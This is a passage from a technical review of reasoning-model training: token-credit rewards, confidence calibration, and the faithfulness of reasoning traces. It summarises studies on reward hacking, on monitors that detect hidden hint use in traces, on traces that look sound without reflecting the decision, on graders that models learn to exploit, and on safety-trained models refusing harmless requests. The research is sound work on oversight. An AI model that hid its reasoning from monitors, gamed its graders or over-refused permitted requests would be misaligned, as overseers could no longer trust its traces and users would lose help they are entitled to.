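All these rewards give every token of a trace the same credit. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, start with the log-probability reward and then adjust the credit for each reasoning token. They show the model the correct answer in the prompt and measure how much more probable this makes each token of the trace:

token signal = log p(token | question, answer, trace so far) − log p_original(token | question, trace so far)

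The second term uses a frozen copy of the original model. If the model could use the answer perfectly, and the two copies were otherwise identical, these signals would add up to the trace's log-probability under the posterior minus its log-probability under the model. The method thus spreads a version of the posterior weight over individual tokens.

The raw signals are noisy, so Piao and Park limit extreme values and scale each one to a number ω between −1 and 1. If A is the trace's advantage, each reasoning token gets:

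token advantage = A + 0.1 · |A| · ω

When A is 1, the tokens' advantages are between 0.9 and 1.1. The adjustment cannot turn a reward into a penalty or the reverse. Like RLPR, GeneralThinker has no supervised training on the reference answer.

Piao and Park trained Qwen2.5 models on about 21,000 questions and tested them with greedy decoding:

| Average accuracy | Before | Right-or-wrong reward | Log-probability reward | GeneralThinker |
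|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mathematics and science tests | 28.8% | 31.5% | 31.5% | 34.0% |
| Four general tests | 31.2% | 34.6% | 36.4% | 37.0% |

The log-probability reward again matched the right-or-wrong reward on mathematics and science and did better on the general questions. The benefit of adjusting individual tokens is less certain. More than half of the 2.5-point gain on mathematics and science comes from one competition test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 20% to 30%. On the general tests, using the token signals without the limits lowered accuracy from 36.4% to 34.3%. Piao and Park also caution that the signal may favour tokens that resemble or reveal the answer, whether or not they helped produce it.

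### Rewarding a thought for the next token

*RLP* applies a log-probability reward to ordinary text. The "answer" is simply the next token in a document, and the reward is how much a thought improves the model's prediction of it:

reward = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p_baseline(next token | text)

If the thought raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log 2.5, or 0.916. If the thought lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is log 0.5, or −0.693. The average reward equals the reduction in next-token loss relative to the baseline.

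RLP is the reverse of decision-only training. It treats the reward as a constant, so gradients flow only through the thought's tokens, and it applies no loss to the next token. The model's predictions can improve only if it writes better thoughts or if training on thoughts changes weights it also uses for prediction.

The baseline is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without first generating a thought. After each step, it keeps 99.9% of its old weights and takes 0.1% from the current model. This lag is meant to discourage *reward hacking*, where a model raises its reward without doing the task better. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. That concern is relevant here because the model being trained calculates much of its own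 reward.

In the published algorithm, however, the baseline has no effect on the update. The algorithm samples several thoughts for each piece of text and subtracts their average reward from the reward of each one. The baseline score is the same for all of these thoughts, so it cancels out, and the update depends only on how the thoughts compare with each other, as with the other log-probability rewards. The baseline can still be used to measure whether thinking helps at all.

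The experiments used a mixture of ordinary pretraining text, with one randomly chosen token per document as the target. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 30.3% on mathematics and science tests before RLP and 36.0% after it. Ordinary next-token training on the same text raised the average to only 30.9%. After all the models had the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the gap narrowed, with RLP at 42.5% and ordinary training at 39.9%.

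Generating thoughts takes far more computation than ordinary training, so in a separate test, next-token training used 35 times as much text to match the computation used by RLP. RLP still scored higher, at 43.4% compared with 38.0%.

A 12-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, improved much more, from 42.8% to 61.3%. But the original model had scored 25% on GPQA, a four-option science test, which is no better than guessing, so some of the gain may have come from learning to reason and answer in the expected form. After the later training stages, the difference narrowed to 2.8 points (68.1% against 65.3%).

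*RLP* also compares its method with an earlier one, RPT, which gives a right-or-wrong reward for predicting the next token. With the same amount of input text, RLP averaged 43.3% and RPT 41.7%. With equal computation, RLP led by about 7 points. The methods also choose their target tokens differently, so the logarithm may not account for the whole gap.

Long thoughts remained useful under RLP. With a limit of 64 tokens per thought, the model averaged 11.5%, well below its score before training. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it averaged 42.2%, and doubling that limit added almost nothing. The log-probability reward therefore doesn't always eliminate long reasoning. RLP differs from the proof experiments in two ways that may matter. Its target is a single token, which leaves no room to reason while answering, and it has no supervised part that could improve the prediction without the thought.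 Removing only the supervised part from the proof experiments would help show which difference matters more.

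## Is the answer's probability after reasoning well calibrated?

Training on a log-probability reward gives a model a lower perplexity on reference answers, but a user can't judge from a low perplexity how far to trust a particular answer. For that, the model's confidence has to be *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 are right. A reasoning model has several probabilities that could serve as its confidence, and they can differ widely.

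### Three probabilities for one answer

Suppose the question in the two-trace case has only two possible answers, A and B, and A is correct. After trace 1, the model gives A a probability of 0.9. After trace 2, it gives A 0.2 and B 0.8.

The *single-trace confidence* is the probability the model assigns to its answer after the one trace it wrote. A run through trace 1 usually ends in A with a confidence of 0.9, and a run through trace 2 usually ends in B with a confidence of 0.8. The model's probability averaged over the traces is 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B. A user who sees only a run through trace 2 therefore usually gets the wrong answer, B, with a confidence of 0.8, although the model gives B in fewer than a third of its runs.

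The probability of the whole output, trace 1 followed by A, is 0.63. For real outputs, this probability is too small to use, partly because the model could have worded the same reasoning in many other ways. Researchers who want a confidence from the full output use a per-token average instead.

The simplest way to estimate the averaged probability is to run the model repeatedly and count how often it gives each answer. In the two-trace case, the estimate for A has a standard error of 0.15 with 10 runs and 0.065 with 50. A more precise method is to append A to each sampled trace and average the probabilities the model assigns to it. This removes the randomness in sampling the answer and lowers the standard error for 50 runs to 0.045. The advantage disappears when every trace almost completely determines its answer.

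Averaging each run's confidence in its own answer, by contrast, mixes confidence in A with confidence in B and so hides the disagreement between runs. If the model gives its favoured answer after every trace, that average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* is a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. Let q be the confidence, and let a be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The two most common rules are:

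Brier score = (q − a)²

log loss = −a · log q − (1 − a) · log(1 − q)

If an answer is right with probability p and the model's confidence in it is q, the average Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Changing q affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p. For an answer with a 69% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.69 gives an average Brier score of 0.214 and an average log loss of 0.619. A confidence of 0.9 raises them to 0.258 and 0.787.

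The absolute error, |q − a|, is not a proper scoring rule. When the true probability is 0.69, reporting 0.69 gives an average error of 0.428, while reporting 1 gives only 0.31, so minimizing this error encourages exaggerated confidence.

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose 100 questions all behave like the two-trace case, and the model gives its favoured answer after each trace. About 70 answers are right with confidence 0.9, and 30 are wrong with confidence 0.8. The error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31.

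Taking the majority answer over many runs would make every answer right, but with a confidence of 0.69 the calibration error would still be 0.31, now because of underconfidence. The Brier score, however, would improve from 0.199 to 0.096.

A model can get a low calibration error by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Many studies therefore also report *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

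### What likelihood training calibrates

Next-token training minimises log loss, which might be enough to produce calibrated answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains when it should be. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, across all its wordings, but is right only 60% of the time in such cases. Lowering the probability of all those wordings would reduce the training loss, and training should find such an easy improvement. But the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, so it must be able to predict roughly how likely it is to end up with each answer before it writes anything.

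A model that reasons through a hard problem usually can't predict at the start how likely it is to reach each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that reasoning could break the calibration of the averaged probability. They tested this in over 650 experiments, sampling 50 responses to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. Pretrained models of all sizes were well calibrated when they answered directly. When the same models reasoned first, they were underconfident on mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right, but only a small majority of responses gave it, as in the two-trace case.

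Later training also affects calibration. Of three related versions of Mistral-7B, the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned models were better calibrated than the one that was also trained with direct preference optimisation, which does not use a proper scoring rule. The joint loss is a proper score for the whole text, but these results show that it doesn't guarantee a calibrated answer when the model reasons before answering.

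### When the trace has settled on an answer

The single-trace confidence usually errs in the other direction. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested five models that read images as well as text. They prompted four of them to answer either directly or after a trace, and compared the results. The fifth model always reasons. The four test sets covered general knowledge, mathematics, expert-level questions and pet breed recognition.

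They computed the single-trace confidence as the product of the answer tokens' probabilities. They also sampled ten outputs per question and measured *agreement*, the share that gave the most common answer, which estimates the averaged probability. These are the calibration errors on MathVista, the mathematics test:

| Model | Single-trace, no reasoning | Single-trace, reasoning | Agreement, no reasoning | Agreement, reasoning |
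|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.397 | 0.513 | 0.521 | 0.268 |
| InternVL3-9B | 0.047 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.214 | 0.224 | 0.242 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.234 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | – | 0.189 | – | 0.082 |

Reasoning worsened the calibration of the answer tokens in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and test set that allow a comparison, and raised their mean error across all 16 from 0.245 to 0.321. It improved the calibration of agreement among samples in all 16, lowering the mean error from 0.337 to 0.236. An error of 0.236 is still large, so sampling does not make these models well calibrated.

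Welch and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to *implicit answer conditioning*. A trace often states its conclusion before the answer begins, so the answer tokens only repeat it. Their probability measures how well the answer fits the trace, whether or not the trace is right. Zhai and colleagues saw the same pattern in their games, where actions had probabilities close to 1 once the model had written a thought.

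Several tests support this explanation. Welch and colleagues measured the final answer's probability at successive points in the trace and found that it rose at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers. In another test, on 200 MathVista questions, they had a model reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation. The log-probability of its answer was clearly below zero in the first round but close to zero from the second round onwards, which means a probability close to 1. This is an extreme case because the model could see its earlier answers. Ordinary use produces a weaker version of the effect.

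They also replaced every mention of the final answer in the trace with a placeholder, which hides the text from the model, unlike a loss mask, and scored the same answer again. They measured how well the confidence picked out wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On 3,900 general-knowledge questions, hiding the answer raised the score from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, hiding the answer raised it only from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. A mathematical trace can imply its answer without stating it, so removing the explicit mentions leaves much of the trace's effect on confidence.

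*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026), a smaller study using 300 GSM8K problems, reports that the calibration error of a score computed from token probabilities rose steadily as the trace went on, from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. The rise may mean only that the model got more of the long problems wrong, because the score was nearly constant, between 0.80 and 0.82 at the first step, and only long solutions have an eighth step.

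Zhao's other, more useful result comes from sampling five answers after each step to estimate how the averaged probability changes as the trace develops. Traces in which uncertainty about the answer fell at every step led to the right answer 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the rest. The total fall in uncertainty did not predict correctness, since a model can also become certain of a wrong answer.

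### Why the full output can look better calibrated

The reasoning tokens' own probabilities might reveal doubts that the answer tokens no longer show. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared the average probability of the answer tokens with the average over the full output. They tested five models on three sets of mathematics problems. Each cell gives accuracy, then the calibration error from the answer tokens, then the error from all tokens:

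| Model | SVAMP | GSM8K | GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% / 0.169 / 0.057 | 82% / 0.166 / 0.053 | 35% / 0.622 / 0.457 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82% / 0.175 / 0.068 | 78% / 0.218 / 0.124 | 26% / 0.725 / 0.636 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 73% / 0.244 / 0.164 | 65% / 0.304 / 0.253 | 32% / 0.637 / 0.588 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 94% / 0.057 / 0.032 | 94% / 0.062 / 0.035 | 70% / 0.298 / 0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 97% / 0.028 / 0.017 | 96% / 0.042 / 0.006 | 81% / 0.190 / 0.144 |

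The average over all tokens had the lower error in all 15 cases. This is surprising, because the probabilities of reasoning tokens also depend on choices of wording that have nothing to do with correctness. If two words would work equally well, each may get a probability near 0.5, regardless of how much probability the model gives the answer.

This is partly because variation in wording affects right and wrong outputs alike, and much of its randomness averages out over hundreds of tokens. A small difference in the other tokens can then be detected. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the running average tended to rise during outputs that ended in a right answer and fall during those that ended in a wrong one. Ma and colleagues conclude that useful evidence accumulates over the whole trace.

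The table also suggests a less favorable explanation. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, DeepSeek-R1-8B's average confidence over all tokens was 0.89 on SVAMP, 0.90 on GSM8K and 0.91 on GSMHard, while its accuracy fell from 73% to 32%. Llama-3.2-3B and both Qwen models show the same pattern. Variation in wording seems to lower average confidence from nearly 1 to a fairly stable level, which happens to be close to the accuracy on easy problems. On hard problems, confidence stays about the same while accuracy falls, so the error is much larger.

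Trace length may also explain some of the signal. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examines methods that filter traces by token confidence and concludes that much of what they detect is length, since shorter traces are more often right.

Labelled examples can correct poorly calibrated confidence. Ma and colleagues used *isotonic regression*, which fits a rising curve from raw confidence to observed accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, it cut the error of the answer-token average from 0.622 to 0.064, and as few as 50 labelled examples gave substantial improvements. A curve fitted on one dataset doesn't always work on another. One fitted to Llama's outputs on GSM8K reduced the error on GSMHard by 0.209, but one fitted on GSMHard raised the error on GSM8K by 0.189.

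### Adding a Brier term to the reward

A model can also state its confidence as a number after its answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence than comparable models that don't reason, and attributes this to the way they revise their confidence as they reason. A reward based only on whether the answer is right doesn't encourage calibration, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

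Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from the usual reward, a method they call RLCR:

reward = a − (q − a)²

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model gives it confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

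Log loss is also proper, but it cannot replace the Brier score here because the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever its chance of success was below about 65%. For example, an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0, while an honest attempt with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can never exceed 1.

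Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often had reason to be unsure. They also tested it on six other datasets:

| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
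|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The answer tokens' probabilities were poorly calibrated because, as Welch and colleagues later explained, the model had usually already committed to an answer in its trace. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, but an error of 0.21 remained on unfamiliar questions.

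RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Removing that analysis raised the error on HotpotQA only to 0.09, and adding one to the model trained on the ordinary reward left its error at 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Sampling several analyses of the same answer and averaging their confidences helped a little more. Because the answer is fixed, the average doesn't account for other traces that would have led to a different answer.

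Later tests support the method. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same formula, written as a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. On factual questions, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

### Different targets before and after reasoning

In the two-trace case, confidences of 0.69 and 0.9 can both be accurate, because 0.69 measures the model's chances before it reasons and 0.9 measures its chances after trace 1.

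CALIBER trains a model to state both kinds of confidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, have the model write one number before its trace and another after its answer. Each has its own Brier-style reward:

reward before reasoning = 1 − (q_before − pass rate)²

reward after reasoning = 1 − (q_after − a)²

The pass rate here comes from several attempts at the same question. There are also rewards for a right answer and the correct format.

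The choice of target probably matters more after reasoning than before. Averaged over attempts, (q − a)² equals (q − pass rate)² plus an amount that doesn't depend on q. Before reasoning, training on the correctness of a single answer would therefore lead to the same ideal confidence as training on the pass rate, but with more noise. After reasoning, the pass rate would be the wrong target, because it would train the model to state 0.69 whether the trace was good or bad.

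Finlay and colleagues trained two Cohere models on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They compared CALIBER with RLCR and with a version that swapped the two targets. The table gives calibration errors for the confidence stated after reasoning:

| Model and test | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | Swapped targets | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
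| 7B, GPQA (science) | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.123 | 0.093 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.128 | 0.082 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.529 | 0.296 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| 30B, GPQA (science) | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.143 | 0.025 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.256 | 0.111 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.536 | 0.399 |

RLCR again gave much better calibration than the right-or-wrong reward in every row. It hardly changed accuracy on mathematics, but the 30B model's accuracy on GPQA was 42.8% with RLCR, compared with 59.9% with the right-or-wrong reward and 58.0% with CALIBER. Matching the targets to their positions helped in every row except the first, and helped most on unfamiliar questions. All the methods still failed on SimpleQA, where the models got only about 5% of the questions right and were far too confident.

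The mathematics results need some caution because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report. Calibration error also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Another method in their comparison, which stated a single confidence before reasoning, had a calibration error of only 0.023 on mathematics with the 30B model. But its AUROC, which does measure that separation, was 0.508, barely better than chance, compared with 0.797 for CALIBER.

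Training the confidence stated before reasoning was difficult. Attempts at the same question share one pass rate, so their rewards for this confidence differ little, and the other rewards outweigh those differences. Finlay and colleagues had to train it alone first, which took 400 of the 500 training steps for the 7B model. Reasoning then changed the model's confidence only modestly. On unfamiliar questions, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

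### When the target is a proportion of people

Some questions have no single right answer. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained models to predict how people choose between gambles. In one problem, option A pays $27 for certain, and option B has a 90% chance of paying $25 and a 10% chance of paying $92. About 71% of people chose B. A model that always predicts B names the majority choice correctly but gets the distribution wrong.

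What the model learns from that 71% depends on the training objective. Suppose each training example is one person's choice. As in the earlier example with a 60–40 split, rewarding the model for matching the choice drives it towards always predicting B, while log loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.71.

A model that reasons can give B a probability of 0.71 in two ways. Every trace could leave B at 0.71, or 71% of the traces could settle on B and the rest on A. The marginal likelihood is the same either way, but the single-trace log-probability reward suits only the first, because a trace that has ruled out B gets a huge penalty whenever the person chose B. If traces tend to settle on one option, as Welch and colleagues found, only the average over traces can reproduce the proportion.

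Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model write the percentages as numbers. The information is then in the text, and the probability of the tokens "71" measures only how sure the model is of that figure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 13,102 problems in three ways. One version learned to write the percentages directly through ordinary fine-tuning, and another did the same with a loss mask over everything except the percentages. The third used reinforcement learning to reason first, with this reward for its prediction:

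reward = 1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share|

Absolute error is safe here because the target is a proportion, so an exact match earns the full reward. If the targets were individual choices, it would reward pushing predictions toward 0 or 1. Even with proportions, it rewards predicting the median of the model's probability distribution instead of the mean. If the share is 60% with probability 0.6 and 90% with probability 0.4, the best prediction is 60% under absolute error and 72% under squared error.

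On 1,462 new problems, the mean squared errors were 0.0144 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.0155 with the mask and 0.0148 with reasoning, all equivalent to a typical error of about 12 percentage points. The differences were not statistically significant, so reasoning neither measurably improved nor harmed the predicted proportions. With a weaker 2-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning did significantly worse than both kinds of fine-tuning. In its reasoning, that model failed to compute and compare the gambles' expected values. The fine-tuned versions, which wrote no reasoning, predicted the percentages about as well as the larger model.

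## Does the choice of loss change whether the reasoning explains the decision?

A model can be accurate and well calibrated even if its trace has little to do with how it reached its decision. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the decision. Anyone who reads traces to check a model's motives or find its mistakes depends on faithfulness. None of the objectives compared so far measures it, but they can all affect it.

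### Copying, reinforcing and grading a trace

Training can act on the probability of a trace in three ways that discussions often run together. They differ in which trace they use and in what multiplies its gradient:

imitation: ∇ log p(written trace | x)

outcome reward: R(y) · ∇ log p(sampled trace | x)

graded trace: [R(y) + c · S(z)] · ∇ log p(sampled trace | x)

R(y) is the score for the decision, S(z) is a score for what the trace says, and c is the weight on that score.

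Suppose a hint in the question leads a model to the right answer. Training the model to imitate a textbook derivation teaches it to write that derivation, even if the hint still determines its answer. An outcome reward gives the same credit to a trace that mentions the hint and one that omits it, if both reach the right answer. A grader that penalizes mentions of the hint trains the model to omit them, while one that rewards them trains the model to include them. All three methods include the reasoning tokens in the update, but only the grader evaluates the reasoning itself.

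### Why a useful trace need not explain anything

A trace carries the computation from one token to the next, but Levy and colleagues argue that it can do this without explaining the computation. Their example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and so on), each of which depends on all the earlier ones. The program needs the first five numbers to calculate 42, but they don't explain the calculation because they don't show the multiplications and additions.

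In their view, readers who treat a trace as an explanation assume that it is complete and that its words mean the same to the model as to the reader. But a program could calculate two Catalan numbers at a time and write down only the second, leaving the trace incomplete. A program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would work equally well, but a reader would misinterpret the numbers.

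This argument shows that a useful trace can be unfaithful, but not how often that happens. Levy and colleagues note that when training optimises only the final answer, the trace only has to help produce that answer. A joint loss on readable traces also constrains the wording, but a model can match the wording without using it as a reader would expect.

### What imitation copies

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) provides a clear case of this. Patel fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on traces written by puzzle-solving programs. The hardest puzzles were cryptarithms, in which symbols stand for unknown digits and operations. A program could solve 71% of them by trying possibilities and backtracking. Each step of its trace recorded a small calculation, followed by a verdict to keep or drop a candidate.

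After fine-tuning, the model's arithmetic was right on 97–100% of lines, but its verdicts were right only 16–57% of the time. In one trace, it needed a product ending in 4, correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and then concluded that nothing matched. It had learned to write verdicts but not to base them on the calculations. It solved at most 7% of the puzzles whose operator had appeared in the examples.

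When Patel revealed which digit each symbol stood for, so that every step could follow from the previous ones, accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%. The source of the trace also mattered on a separate bit-manipulation task. Hand-written traces that skipped the search for the rule left accuracy at about 5%, while training on the model's own successful traces raised accuracy from 52.6% to 67.8%.

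### What an outcome reward does to the trace

With an outcome reward, the effect on the trace depends on which traces happen to precede right answers. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models with GRPO for 800 steps, rewarding only accuracy and format. They then added hints to test questions and had another model, the monitor, judge from the trace whether the hint had influenced the answer. They measured *monitorability* as the monitor's detection rate multiplied by its rate of correctly raising no alarm.

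Monitorability rose by between 0.06 and 0.17 in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and +0.09 from that early peak. The early figures are maximums over several checkpoints, so chance probably inflates them a little. Training on instruction-following tasks helped most. Gains in accuracy did not reliably bring gains in monitorability.

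The higher scores were associated with more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, but the answer did not depend more strongly on the trace. These traces may therefore have become more informative to a reader without having more influence on the decision.

Other studies found effects in different directions, partly because they measured different things. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanations help to predict its behaviour. In the Olmo 3 models, this measure rose during post-training and was highest for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after its last stage of reinforcement learning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) used a judge model to rate the faithfulness of reasoning traces from models that read images, and found that it often fell during reinforcement learning. The thought collapse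 in the card-playing agents described earlier is an extreme case.

### Deciding whether to speak

*Why2Speak*, from August 2026, compares several of these objectives on one task. An assistant follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to intervene, for example to correct a false claim, or stay silent. The dataset has about 173,000 decision points from 16,000 synthetic conversations, and intervening is right at about 13% of the decision points.

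The main model was Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without thinking. One version was trained on the direct-answer loss. Another was trained on the decision-only loss, using the model's own traces but only those that had led to the right decision. Two more versions were trained with GRPO. One was rewarded for correct decisions, and the other received an extra 30% when cutting the trace short would have changed the decision.

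The published error rates imply that the 400 test cases contained 38 real opportunities to intervene, which gives these counts:

| Training | Thinking | Opportunities taken (of 38) | Wrong interventions (of 362) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 37 | 358 | 0.096 |
| None | On | 16 | 84 | 0.536 |
| Direct-answer loss | Off | 35 | 100 | 0.620 |
| Direct-answer loss | On | 29 | 226 | 0.367 |
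| Decision-only loss | On | – | – | 0.455 |
| GRPO, correct decisions | On | 23 | 119 | 0.520 |
| GRPO, with bonus | On | 20 | 92 | 0.549 |

Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on interventions and on silences. A model that never spoke would score 0.475 on this test, and none of the versions that reason scores far above that.

The direct-answer loss produced the best decisions but no trace to inspect, and it made the model much worse when thinking was on. The decision-only loss preserved a trace in about 99% of outputs but did not improve the decisions. Its training examples were all cases the model had already got right, so they did little to correct the model's confident mistakes.

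*Why2Speak* attributes the fall in macro-F1 after decision-only training to a mismatch in the data. Half of the training examples were interventions, compared with the usual 13%, and the model spoke too readily, with a macro-F1 of only 0.357. Its AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold for speaking, rose from 0.637 before training to 0.66. But macro-F1 was still only 0.455 when the training data contained the usual 13%, so the mismatch doesn't explain the whole decline. The paper gives no AUROC for that version, and chance might account for some of the decline because the test had so few opportunities.

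These results are about calibration only in the sense of where the model sets its threshold. *Why2Speak* does not report how well the model's probabilities match its accuracy. It reports that the decision token had a probability near 1 whether the trace was intact, missing or corrupted, so one could not tell from that probability whether the trace mattered.

Reinforcement learning changed little. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all the attempts earned the same reward, so those groups gave GRPO no training signal. More varied sampling and larger groups reduced that share to about 3 in 16, but performance levelled off at the same point.

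To find out when the model reached its decision, the researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict the decision from the model's hidden states. Before the trace, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 from the conversation text alone. It was about the same three-quarters of the way through the trace and reached 0.976 at the end. For the direct-answer model, the probe's AUROC was 0.997 before any output. The reasoning model therefore seems to decide while it writes, though a probe at the end of a trace may only detect a conclusion already in the text.

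A second test altered the trace and checked whether the decision changed. Cutting off the second half changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect of cutting a trace therefore comes from disturbing the expected format, but the gap of 12.6 percentage points is evidence that the content also has some influence.

After GRPO on correct decisions, that gap was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points in three runs. With the bonus, it was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points. All six gaps were smaller than the original model's 12.6 points, even though the bonus was meant to increase the trace's influence. The bonus had no filler control, so a model could receive it by depending on the presence of a trace rather than its content.

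*Why2Speak* reports these results for the original and GRPO models but not for the decision-only version. The experiment shows that a model can keep writing traces under the decision-only loss, but not whether those traces still influence the decision.

### Refusals that the opening already implies

Reasoning seems to have less influence when a model decides whether to refuse a harmful request. In June 2026, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested four open reasoning models on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts (*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*). A probe on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning trace predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95.

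They also cut traces short and generated eight responses from each shortened version. They measured variation as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of those responses that refuse. If refusal were a coin flip, this measure would average 0.875. After the first 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2, roughly what a 95% refusal rate would give. Later sentences in the trace often looked like reconsideration, but in about 74% of these cases the outcome was already nearly certain.

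Turning thinking on changed the usual outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

This appears to contradict the probe results in *Why2Speak*, but *Why2Speak* compared its probe with a control classifier that read the whole conversation, while Ri and colleagues used a control that read only the first token of the trace. Their probe may partly detect how obviously harmful a prompt is, in which case an early decision would be reasonable. They acknowledge that some prompts need no deliberation. Developers also train models extensively to refuse, but less to decide when to interrupt a conversation.

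Ri and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained to reason more carefully about safety. These models refused more requests, including harmless ones, but their reasoning traces had no more influence on the outcome.

### Grading the steps

A more direct approach is to reward the trace's content. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a *process reward* as the sum of scores for the intermediate steps, whereas an outcome reward is for the final answer.

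*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared process rewards with outcome rewards on mathematics, using small models. Training on process rewards alone raised the share of correct answers from 33% to 64%. A weighting of 90% process reward and 10% outcome reward produced the most valid traces. But process rewards alone made the model wordy, so the length of its traces differed from the reference solution by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for outcome rewards.

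*GRACE* (2026) scores each reasoning step by whether it is faithful to the documents the model was given. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model was rewarded only for the task, it got better at the task, but its faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both task performance and faithfulness, in this model and in two larger ones.

These scores measure whether the steps are correct or supported by a text. A model could score well by giving a sound argument for a decision it had reached in some other way. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that the graders are usually trained models, so they can be biased, and the model in training can learn to exploit them.

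### When feedback on the output reaches the trace

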